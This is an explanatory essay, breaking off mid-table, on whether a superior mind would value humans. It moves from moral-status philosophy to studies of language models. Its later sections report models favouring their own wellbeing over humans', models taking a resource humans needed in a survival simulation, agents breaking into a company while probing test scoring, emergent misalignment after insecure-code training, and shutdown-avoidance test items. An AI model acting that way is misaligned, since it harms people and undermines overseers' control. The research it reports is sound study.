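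These odds imply only a small difference in the share of people who were vegetarian. If 4.5% of people with average scores were vegetarian, the first figure implies about 6% of those who scored 15 points higher and 8% of those who scored 30 points higher. So more than nine in ten of the highest-scoring children grew up to eat meat. Some of the vegetarians may also have avoided meat for their health rather than out of concern for animals.

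### Why the human pattern may not extend further

Extending these trends to a superior intelligence would be a mistake. If each 15 points of IQ multiplied the odds of vegetarianism by 1.38 across the whole range, half of people with an IQ of about 240 would be vegetarian. No one has ever measured an IQ that high, so we have no data on how common vegetarianism would be there.

Studies of humans also compare minds that are alike in most ways other than intelligence. Nearly all the participants had parents and friends, could feel pain, and were capable of sympathy. Intelligence may help people who already have some sympathy to see where it should apply, for example by making them realise that a pig can suffer much as their dog can. But it would not give sympathy to a mind that had none.

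Clever people's beliefs also depend on where they grow up. In Britain in the late twentieth century, clever children tended to stay in education longer and to mix with people who disapproved of racism. In a society whose universities taught that some races were inferior, clever children might have learned that instead. Jedinger and Burger (2021), in *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, found a correlation of only 0.07 between cognitive ability and conservative views on economics, across 20 sets of results from some 46,000 people. Intelligence evidently doesn't push people strongly towards one end of the political spectrum on every subject.

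Some superior minds would also resemble us more than others. Bostrom suggests that aliens from a social species might have feelings such as group loyalty. Intelligence could lead them to extend these feelings to outsiders. An AI would have such feelings only if its training produced them, and that training might also give it our acceptance of eating animals that we believe can suffer.

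## Whether a superior mind would be right to count humans for less

Many people believe they are entitled to eat pigs, often on the grounds that a pig has a simpler mind than a person. If that is a good reason, a superior mind might have an equally good reason to put its own interests before ours. What most people prefer in rescue dilemmas doesn't settle whether this would be justified. Even if a superior mind knew the answer, it could choose not to act on it.

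### The consistency challenge

The problem has the form of an argument:

1. Humans are right to put themselves before animals.
2. What makes this right is that humans have greater mental capacities.
3. If greater capacities justify putting humans before animals, they also justify putting any being before another whose capacities are as far below its own.
4. A superior mind's capacities would be as far above ours as ours are above an animal's.
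5. So a superior mind would be right to put itself before humans.

The animal analogy predicts how a superior mind would treat us. The consistency challenge asks whether we could fairly complain about it.

Robert Nozick posed this challenge in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined visitors from another planet who pass in childhood through every stage of moral development that psychologists have found in humans, and then through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us, but they report that completing them let them see that humans may be sacrificed for the visitors' benefit. Nozick warned that a later stage is not always a better one, since senility is also a late stage.

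The main replies reject different parts of the argument, and each has a price.

| View | Response to the argument | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | Rejects step 1 where the interests are similar | Giving up much of what people do to animals |
| Threshold | Rejects step 3 | Explaining why the line lies just below humans |
| Hierarchy | Accepts the conclusion | Giving up humans' place at the top |
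| Loyalty | Rejects step 2 | Allowing other species the same loyalty |

Step 4 is also open to doubt, because the capacities that make a mind good at planning may not be the ones that matter morally. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel assumes that an AI with no conscious experience would fall far short of being a person, however impressive it was as a machine. He also imagines a planet-sized system that feels the pleasure of 10³⁰ human orgasms every second but never has a thought. It would rank far above us on some theories and would not be a person on others.

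People have never had to choose between these theories. As Schwitzgebel points out, humans seem to have richer feelings, better reasoning and more varied achievements than any other animal, so they rank first under every theory. A superior intelligence might reason better than we do but have no feelings. If only feelings matter, it would have no interests to put before ours. The rest of the argument matters only if the superior mind has interests.

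### Equal weight for similar interests

Peter Singer thinks people are wrong to put humans first when a human and an animal have similar interests at stake. According to *Science and Speciesism*, critics of speciesism rely on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of species. A pig's pain would then matter as much as an equally intense human pain that lasted as long.

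Equal consideration doesn't require identical treatment. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) gives the example of genetically engineered mice with different needs from ordinary mice. People owe compassion to both groups, so the two have the same moral status, even though compassion requires treating them differently. Douglas's *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* describes philosopher David DeGrazia's similar view that all sentient beings have the same status but we owe some of them more. A person who dies usually loses plans and friendships that a mouse never had, so someone who holds this view can still save the person first.

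Under this principle, a superior mind could not dismiss a human's pain just because the human was less intelligent. People could appeal to the principle against Nozick's visitors, but only if they were willing to apply it to pigs too. They would then have to give up most meat and many animal experiments. That would be a large sacrifice, but it is no evidence that the principle is false, since people who profited from slavery also had a lot to lose by admitting that slavery was wrong.

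The principle protects humans less when the superior mind has more at stake than they do. If that mind can suffer more, or would lose more by dying, it may save itself first for the same reason that we save a person before a mouse.

### A line that humans have already crossed

Kant's later ethics gives humans more protection. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that every rational being, wherever it lives, is an end in itself, which nobody may treat merely as a means. The brilliant inhabitants of Saturn he had imagined thirty years earlier would therefore be wrong to cage Newton, even if they marveled at him as we marvel at an ape.

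Allen Buchanan defends a modern version in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats personhood as a threshold. A person is someone who can reason about what to do and take part in practices of mutual accountability, and all persons have the same moral status. Buchanan thinks someone who became much better at these things would be an enhanced person but not a higher kind of being. Similarly, someone who passes a driving test without a fault gets the same licence as someone who barely passes.

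*Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011) applies a threshold of this kind to advanced aliens called Gorgons. It argues that all moral agents are equal, so a moral Gorgon civilisation would not experiment on a moral species like ours. Speaking of Research campaigns in support of animal experiments, and the threshold suits that position well because it lets humans experiment on mice while ruling out alien experiments on humans.

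This convenience makes critics suspicious. Humans drew the line just beneath themselves, which puts them in the highest group with anyone cleverer. The title of Douglas's paper refers to self-serving bias, which describes the worry well. But a convenient belief can still be true, so critics need to show that the line is in the wrong place.

One objection to step 3 is that humans differ from mice in kind. Two people can make an agreement, and each can demand an explanation if the other breaks it. No one can do this with a mouse. A superior mind might be far better than us at making and judging agreements, but it could still make them with us. If this ability is what matters, step 3 fails, because humans and the superior mind share it and mice lack it.

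This answer is good, but it leaves out babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can't make agreements either. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, explains that philosophers brought such people into the debate about animals because most of us believe it is as wrong to sacrifice them as anyone else, so it seems inconsistent to sacrifice animals with similar capacities. A defender of the answer could judge such people by what is normal for their species, as Cohen, Finnis and Scanlon do, but would then have to explain why species matters after all.

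There might also be another threshold above this one. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, borrows a distinction from Thomas Douglas between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement past a strong threshold affects a being's moral status, while a very large improvement past a weak one could, though moderate improvements make no difference. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. Students in the intermediate class differ in ability but are still placed together. Humans might likewise be one another's equals because they all fall between the same two thresholds.

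In a later post, *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel describes two ways a being could outrank humans even if all humans are equal. It might have so much more of some important capacity that it would differ from us in kind. Or it might have a new capacity that we can't conceive of.

Nozick suggested that humans might not have noticed that their protection was limited. He distinguished three kinds of moral status:

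- Nobody may sacrifice the being for anyone else's sake.
- Others may sacrifice the being, but only for the sake of those higher on the scale.
- Others may sacrifice the being for the sake of those at its own level or above.

People usually place themselves in the first group and animals in the last. But human experience of morality so far can't show whether we belong to the first group or the middle one. If we were in the middle group and had never met anyone higher, the same rules would have applied in every situation we had faced as if we were in the first.

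### A ladder that continues above us

Agar thinks there are probably moral statuses higher than that of persons, and he calls beings who would have them post-persons. Rocks have no moral claim on us, sheep have some and persons have more. Since the mental powers we know of already include several levels, and practical reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks it unlikely that our level is the highest possible. He compares his argument to the case for intelligent life elsewhere, which extrapolates from only one planet.

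The steps from rocks to sheep to persons are weak evidence for a higher level of moral status above persons. Rocks have no minds, so the only boundary within the range of minds is the one between sheep and persons, and one boundary is not much of a pattern. A capacity can also keep increasing without producing new levels, just as a woman keeps getting older but comes of age only once.

Buchanan complains that nobody has explained what a higher status would depend on. Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to understand this, because if the status depended on a form of reasoning, anyone who truly understood that reasoning could do it and would already have the higher status. He thinks we should defer to beings who reason better than we do, just as he accepts from better mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

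But mathematicians have nothing to gain if 0.999… equals 1, whereas Nozick's visitors would gain a great deal if humans were theirs to use. Agar recommends deferring only to sincere beings, but sincere people often make mistakes in their own favour. We would also need evidence that the visitors were good at ethics, and being good at physics or planning would not show that. They might earn some trust by reaching conclusions that went against their own interests.

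#### What higher status would allow

McMahan argues that higher status is possible because protection from being sacrificed comes in degrees. Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to benefit others, but many would allow it to prevent a sufficiently terrible disaster. Agar gives the example of sacrificing a few power plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. Saving a given number of people might justify killing one person but not one post-person.

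Disasters like that are rare, and Agar is more worried about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit. Researchers give monkeys painful and lethal treatments to study Parkinson's disease. Post-persons descended from humans might find us just as useful for studying their own diseases. An AI would have less reason to use us this way, because it would not share our biology.

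Nobody may experiment on an unwilling person to find a cure, even for a terrible disease. Agar considers whether this is because the person can reason about what to do or because she has the highest status of anyone involved. He prefers the second explanation because people accept sacrificing monkeys to benefit humans and feeding carrots to rabbits.

If Agar is right, experimenting on a prisoner could be wrong today but permissible tomorrow because a spaceship had landed on the other side of the world. Nothing about the prisoner would have changed, and the experiment would hurt him just as much. It seems more natural to think that the experiment is wrong because of what it does to him. Experiments on monkeys are also poor evidence for Agar's explanation, since they may themselves be wrong.

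Agar opposes creating post-persons, although he assumes they would behave perfectly and take from humans only what they were entitled to. Humans would therefore have no complaint against post-persons, but could still complain about their creators, who had no duty to create them. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. He also suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in extreme emergencies. Agar answers that the differences in status we know of have large effects.

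Lower status could also mean losing political power. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* compares ordinary humans in this position to children, whom adults exclude from voting, and to disabled adults who can't follow the political systems others have designed. Beings capable of far more complex forms of cooperation might claim the same right to exclude us. Unlike most children, ordinary humans couldn't expect to gain the vote later.

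In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a hierarchy in which an animal's interests count for less than similar human interests. He accepts that the interests of superior beings would count for more than ours. A finely graded hierarchy would also rank humans by ability. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who accepts something close to this and writes that "smarter people DO have more of a right to live." Kagan avoids this result in practice by recommending a few broad levels of status, with all ordinary people at the same level.

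### What lower status and equal status are worth

Even when a being's interests count for less, it often has the stronger claim to help. Suppose a superior mind can prevent either a harm of size 10 to a human or a harm of size 1 to one of its own kind. If it gives human interests a weight of *w* = 0.2, the human's harm counts as 10 × 0.2 = 2, which is more than 1, so it should help the human. More generally, it should help the human whenever *w* is greater than the other being's harm divided by the human's harm, which here is 0.1.

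| Case | Human's stake | Superior being's stake | Weight of human's stake | Comparison | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, minor harm to superior being | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 against 1 | Human |
| Hierarchy, moderate harm to superior being | 10 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 against 3 | Superior being |
| Equal weights, very large gain to superior being | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 against 1,000 | Superior being |

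In the first case, the human might be about to break a leg and the superior being to suffer something as minor as a stubbed toe. A mind that ignored the broken leg would be wrong even by the standards of the hierarchy. Someone can therefore accept that humans have lower status and still deny that they are worthless.

The last case is more worrying for people who rely on equality. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it gets far more well-being than a human would from the same resources. A digital mind might do so because it thinks much faster, feels more intense pleasure or needs very little to live on. Nozick had earlier imagined an extreme example, the utility monster, which always gains more from what it takes than others lose. He used it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as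 much well-being as possible, because utilitarians would have to give the monster everything.

Schwitzgebel imagines an AI that could feel a trillion times as much pleasure as any human can. About a hundred billion people have lived so far. Even if all of them could feel the greatest possible human pleasure at once, the total would be about a tenth of the AI's. He asks whether we should save such a being before ourselves in an emergency, as we would save a baby before a dog in a house fire.

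Giving each individual an equal share would not solve the problem either. Schwitzgebel also describes a being that can split into a thousand copies and merge again. If each copy had a vote, the being could split just before an election and choose the winner. If the copies had to share one vote, any that wanted to stay separate would have hardly any say.

People who believe in equality can avoid some of these results by denying that only total well-being matters. They can hold that everyone has rights that no gain to others, however large, can override, or they can give priority to whoever is worse off. Suppose an extra unit of well-being matters in inverse proportion to how much its recipient already has. A gain is then worth the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new level to the old. If a human goes from 50 to 60, the gain is worth ln(60/50), or about 0.18. If a superior being goes from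 10,000 to 11,000, the gain is worth ln(11,000/10,000), or about 0.10. The human comes first despite gaining only a hundredth as much well-being. But a superior being that was suffering terribly could still come before any human.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive the rest. A utilitarian would judge this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything, and humans could still live very well if the total was large enough. The compromise works less well when there isn't enough for everyone, as might happen while a new AI and humans still depend on the same power stations.

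### Loyalty to one's own kind

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams argued that humans don't need to be cleverer than animals to be justified in putting one another first. As Grau explains, Williams thought there was no cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. Human beings matter more to us, which gives us a reason to help them. People who say that rationality matters and humanity does not are also starting from something they happen to value. In his description of the lecture, published in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, Williams accused such critics of trying to project human attitudes onto the universe.

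Williams also imagined aliens who are cleverer and better than we are. They conclude that the world would be better if they removed us or painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research). He compared resisting the aliens to defending one's culture against a group that wants to absorb it.

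Singer, quoted by Grau, says he would be on the side "that does what is right". He finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever want to remove humanity. But if that were the only way to prevent much greater misery and injustice, he thinks we should accept it. Savulescu would allow humans to resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this avoids Williams's challenge to justify resistance morally without appealing to our humanity.

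If all persons have a right not to be killed, invading aliens who killed humans would be violating it, and their victims could defend themselves without claiming to be more valuable than anybody else. The same right would protect an intelligent alien from humans who wanted to kill it for being ugly. Someone who believes in equal rights can therefore resist the invasion without being loyal to humans in particular.

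Loyalty is also hard to distinguish from prejudice. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of critical teaching notes, asks which group loyalties are acceptable and why preferring humans would not need a justification. A racist also favours people he regards as his own. Grau points out that racists often defend their view with false claims about intelligence, whereas most people who help someone "because she's a human being" feel no need for a further reason. The difference is real, but as Williams granted, it doesn't prove that preferring humans isn't a prejudice.

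Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. Most of us would hardly care, so he concludes that species is morally irrelevant. Grau replies that we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being does not depend on chemistry. If Grau is right, an AI that had lived among us long enough might come to count as one of us, and loyalty would give both sides a reason to look after each other.

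Aliens would have no such connection with humans, and anyone who accepts Williams's argument must, like species-relativists, allow them to be loyal to their own kind. We could resist them but couldn't accuse them of misunderstanding morality. The aliens would probably win, so loyalty gives humans, as the weaker side, little to appeal to.

Still, putting one's own kind first in a rescue doesn't justify killing others. Williams did not think the human prejudice justified cruelty to animals, and Grau defends that prejudice while accepting the case against factory farming. Aliens with this moderate loyalty would save their own kind first and otherwise leave us alone.

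### Are humans too small to matter?

A superior mind might consider the whole universe and conclude that whatever happens on one small planet is unimportant. Guy Kahane's "Our Cosmic Insignificance" (2014) examines this idea and distinguishes how much value something has from how significant it is compared with everything else of value. Physical size doesn't directly affect either, because a galaxy of lifeless rock contains nothing of value that would make humans less significant.

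Suppose life on Earth has a value of 100. If the rest of the universe is empty, Earth has all the value there is, and whether humanity survives is the most important question in the universe. If other civilisations have a combined value of 9,900, Earth has only 1% of the total, but destroying it would still be a loss of 100. In the same way, a patient in a hospital with a thousand beds needs an anaesthetic as much as she would if she were the only patient.

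If a superior mind's life had value, human lives would make up a smaller share of everything that matters, but they would not be worth less. If the mind decided instead that nothing had any value, that conclusion would apply to the mind too. Williams would reject the question, because he thought there was no cosmic point of view to judge from. He and Kahane would still agree that the size of the universe alone gives nobody a reason to neglect humans.

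### Whether being well kept would be enough

A mind could give human interests full weight and still make every important decision for us. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the computers were kind.

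He bases this on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if they never use it. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests and opinions of those it affects. A law need not be arbitrary, because citizens can challenge it and vote out the government. A dog with the run of the house is unfree because its owner could lock it in the kitchen at any time.

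Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI that interfered only for our benefit would be a dictator, since people could not resist it if they disagreed about what is good for them. A promise that the AI would never want to harm us would not be enough, because it could still harm us if it did want to. We would stay free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm us. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests were wrong.

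Pettit proposes testing whether people are free by asking if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks humans would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

Sparrow is right that good treatment doesn't make someone free. It is harder to accept that this freedom is worth more than anything a superior mind could give us. Sparrow concedes that there may be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. A woman whose child is dying might gladly live under a benevolent machine that could cure him. But her neighbours might value their independence more, and a machine that ruled everyone would take that choice away from them.

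People also want to run their own lives, and a mind that gave full weight to human interests would have to include this one. It would let people make some bad decisions, as a good parent does with a grown-up son. But unlike the parent, the mind could take that freedom back. To be free in Pettit's sense, humans would need something that could stop the mind, such as a rival of similar power or a design that required human consent for important decisions. A rival would help only if it was willing to side with humans, who would then depend on its goodwill too.

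## What current AI systems show about how they value humans

Researchers have no superior intelligence to test, but they can question today's AI systems and observe what they do. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their answers result from training on human writing and human approval, and intelligence alone might produce different ones.

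### Dilemmas about humans and animals

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues tested seven language models on some of the rescue dilemmas that psychologists had given to people, asking each model each question 50 times. One set repeated the choices between humans and chimpanzees with a fatal disease. The table gives average answers on the same scale, from 1 (definitely save the first individual) through 4 (either choice is equally right) to 7 (definitely save the second).

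| | Human, equally capable chimpanzee | More capable human, less capable chimpanzee | Less capable human, more capable chimpanzee | More capable human, less capable human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.00 | 1.72 | 4.00 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 1.28 | 6.26 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.86 | 1.48 |
| Grok 3 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 6.20 | 1.00 |
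| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3 | 4.00 | 1.02 | 6.80 | 2.36 |
| People | 1.72 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 3.24 |

All seven models were neutral every time between a human and an equally capable chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five models chose to save it, whereas people still favoured the human. By the rough method used earlier to separate the effects of species and capability, being human moved people's average by about 1.7 points and being more capable moved it by 0.3. The pattern was nearly reversed for the models, at about 0.3 and 2.1.

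Another set used the sinking boats from the study of children by Wilks and colleagues. The models nearly always saved one person and let as many as a hundred animals drown. Each choice to save one human over *x* animals earns log₂(2*x*) points, so someone who always saves the human when *x* is 1, 2, 10 and 100 scores 1 + 2 + 4.3 + 7.6, or about 15. When the other boat held dogs, four models scored the maximum and the lowest-scoring model got 13.4, compared with 9.9 for American adults and 0.2 for children. The models' scores were higher still when the boat held pigs.

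These results seem to conflict, since the models showed no preference for humans in one set and an extreme preference in the other. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models rank individuals by mental capacity and assume that people have much more of it than dogs.

They don't discuss minds above the human level, but their suggestion implies that a model that consistently ranked individuals by capacity would put a superior mind before a human. If the gap were as wide as the one between people and dogs, the model might save one such mind and let a hundred people drown. This is an inference from the results, and it could be wrong. A model might treat everyone above some threshold as equal, as Buchanan does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick did not put the cleverer chimpanzee first even in the original dilemma. And a model that saved the superior mind first might still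 make some effort to help the humans if it could.

The models also may not have been applying a principle at all. The instructions drew attention to mental capacity, and Jotautaitė and colleagues wonder whether the models would have given a plainly irrelevant trait as much weight if the question had stressed it instead. The published dilemmas were probably in the models' training data too.

Other answers in the same study fit ordinary Western habits better than a ranking by capacity. When the researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, the models complied 59% of the time on average. They refused 95% of the time when the sentences were about cats, dogs and dolphins, even though pigs are generally thought to be at least as clever as dogs.

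### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared humans with AIs more directly. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and each model had to answer "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

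They used many such choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of cases.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied how many people an outcome would affect and fitted a curve of the form

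*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people and *a* and *b* are constants for each group. Two numbers of lives are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. On this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues call this selfish.

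The method can turn a weak preference into a ratio as large as ten to one. Suppose a model chooses one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time. In the units of the fitted model, with its random variation set to 1, that is a difference in utility of about 0.46. If *a*, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives, is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power 0.46/*a*. A model with *a* = 1 would value the Japanese life at 1.6 American lives, while one with a weaker response, *a* = 0.2, would value it at ten. These figures are invented and don't explain how GPT-4o's rate came about, but they show that a high rate can reflect indifference to the number of lives as much as a preference for one group.

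The results also depend on whether the model has to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same eleven countries. It ranked the countries unequally on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when a five-point scale included "no preference" as the midpoint, it chose that for every pair.

This is a serious objection to the claim that GPT-4o values some nationalities more, but it doesn't disprove it. Developers train models to give fair-sounding answers, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny a preference when asked directly, just as a manager who says he treats all applicants equally may still hire mostly men. Khan and colleagues also tested only nationalities, so their experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would be neutral between a person's wellbeing and its own.

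The preferences also seem to weaken when models reason before they answer. The online discussion *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* quotes a comment by Mazeika that the exchange rates then come much closer to 1. One participant concluded that the problem would hardly matter in practice, because a model making life-and-death decisions would surely reason first. That is likely for a hospital's triage system, but less likely for one that makes thousands of small decisions a minute.

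Studies with other designs have found less coherent preferences in models. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested models on trade-offs specific to AI. Of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off type, only four showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable pattern. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's ranking of countries also changes with its deployment setting. Preferences that change in this way are poor evidence of a lasting attitude to humans.

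### Do these preferences affect what models do?

A person who loves cats will usually work harder for a cat charity than for a cause she dislikes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same effect in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the forced choices, which covered government policies and lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the others, so the earlier finding of coherent preferences held up.

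The researchers then gave each model writing tasks framed as a competition and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each would fund. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

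The models wrote better when they were told how important the competition was, and their entries won 77% of the time against entries written without that encouragement. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only about 40% of the time against entries with no cause attached, perhaps because developers train models not to assist with harm. But the models' own rankings of lives had no measurable effect on how well they wrote.

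That is reassuring if the worry is that a model's preferences between groups of people are hidden goals it works towards. It is less reassuring about models whose job is to make such choices. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' advice on where to donate did follow their preferences. Similarly, a model's ranking of patients for organ transplants would matter to those patients even if the model didn't care who got one.

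*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested 11 models in a simulation where agents needed resources to survive. They could use permitted supplies, cooperate, or take a forbidden resource that humans critically needed. Some models behaved ethically, some exploited the humans' supply, and others did either depending on the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce. A model that takes the humans' supply when its own is low gives human interests too little weight, at least within the simulation, but that does not mean it has a low opinion of humans.

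How models treat animals is another test of whether they act on the concern they express. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that studies of written answers, including the one by Jotautaitė and colleagues, can't show what models do when they can use tools. In *HarvestBench* (2026), nine models controlled a simulated machine that could run over animals, making 7,201 decisions in total. How often they killed animals varied widely. They ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they were protecting the farmer's property more than the animals. When the researchers removed a passage about behaving morally from the instructions, the models almost always ran the animals over.

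A superior mind whose concern for humans was this fragile would be dangerous. It would protect people when reminded to, but might otherwise ignore their welfare. But the experiment was about animals, and developers put far more effort into training models not to harm people.

### A preference for machine-written text

Laurito and colleagues claimed to have found signs of discrimination against humans in general. Their paper was first released as *AI-AI Bias* (2024) and published in a journal in 2025. In the experiment, language models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models each produced a set of the model-written descriptions, and the same five made the choices.

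On average, the models chose the machine-written text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. People chose those descriptions only 36% of the time, so the machine-written descriptions weren't simply better by human standards.

We might expect an AI that favoured its own kind to favour itself most. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model favoured its own writing beyond that writing's appeal to all the models. The estimated effect was 1.9 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero. The experiment would very probably have detected an effect of five points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both made by OpenAI, didn't favour each other's writing either.

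The models may simply prefer text that resembles their own output, which is a simpler explanation than loyalty to machines as a group. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it. Such a preference could put some human writers at a disadvantage without any hostility towards them.

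The disadvantage could still be serious. If companies used such models to screen job applications, people who wrote their own might lose out to people who had a chatbot write theirs. Both groups would be human, though, so this would not show that the models place a low value on people. The five models in the experiment are also old, and newer ones may choose differently.

### Contempt on request

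Chatbots sometimes say that humans are worthless. PJ Media, an American opinion site, describes one such exchange from September 2026. A user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether AIs were going to kill everyone. Grok replied that it had no desire or plan to kill anyone and that its goals would go better if humanity thrived. The user then told it to play devil's advocate and "be super harsh". In response, Grok called humans "inefficient, emotional parasites" and described their extinction as "the optimal path".

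Grok's second answer is weak evidence of contempt for humans, because the user had asked for the opposite of the first answer and for a harsh tone. Similarly, a student assigned to argue for a homework ban in a school debate hasn't revealed what she thinks of homework. Grok's first answer is also weak evidence of goodwill, since a company would train its chatbot to deny wanting to kill people whether or not the denial was true.

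PJ Media compares Grok's response to *Star Trek*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, whose Agent Smith talks about humans in much the same way. When the writer asked ChatGPT the question without demanding harshness, it produced an argument much like Hawking's, that an AI might harm people without hating them. Both chatbots produced something people had already written, and the wording of the request strongly influenced which text they drew on.

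A model with a stable contempt for humans would express it without being asked, and would keep doing so when users reworded their questions. It would also act on that contempt, for instance by doing worse work for people it thought stupid. A few shocking replies can't establish any of this, especially when users share the most shocking ones and ignore the rest.

AI systems can do real harm without hostile words or any evident contempt for people. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

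### Contempt as a side effect of training

Models that express hostility without being prompted to are more worrying. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model to write computer code with security flaws. Afterwards, it sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AIs should rule over humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

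Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues emphasise in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the effect is uneven. After the narrow training, a model may answer some questions well and others terribly. They found that the model's internal activity while reading a question, recorded before that training, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The model's earlier learning evidently helps determine where the bad behaviour appears.

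One explanation is that a model learns from human writing how many kinds of characters behave, including the villainous machine. Training it to do one villainous thing may make it more likely to act like that character in general. This would explain why training a model to write unsafe code could lead it to talk about ruling humanity, an otherwise unrelated subject.

These models began to express contempt for humans because extra training taught them a bad habit, not because they had become more intelligent. This is a small practical illustration of the orthogonality thesis, since much the same abilities went with two very different attitudes. It also shows that developers can accidentally worsen a model's attitude to people while training it for something else.

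### Stories about hostile AI

If models learn to act like villains from human writing, people who write about hostile AI might be helping to create it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models from scratch on the same general text but with different amounts of writing about AI. The models were small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

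The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

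Tice and colleagues then asked the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and asking which of two actions an AI assistant would take. The bad option usually offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether what the models had learned carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

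| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
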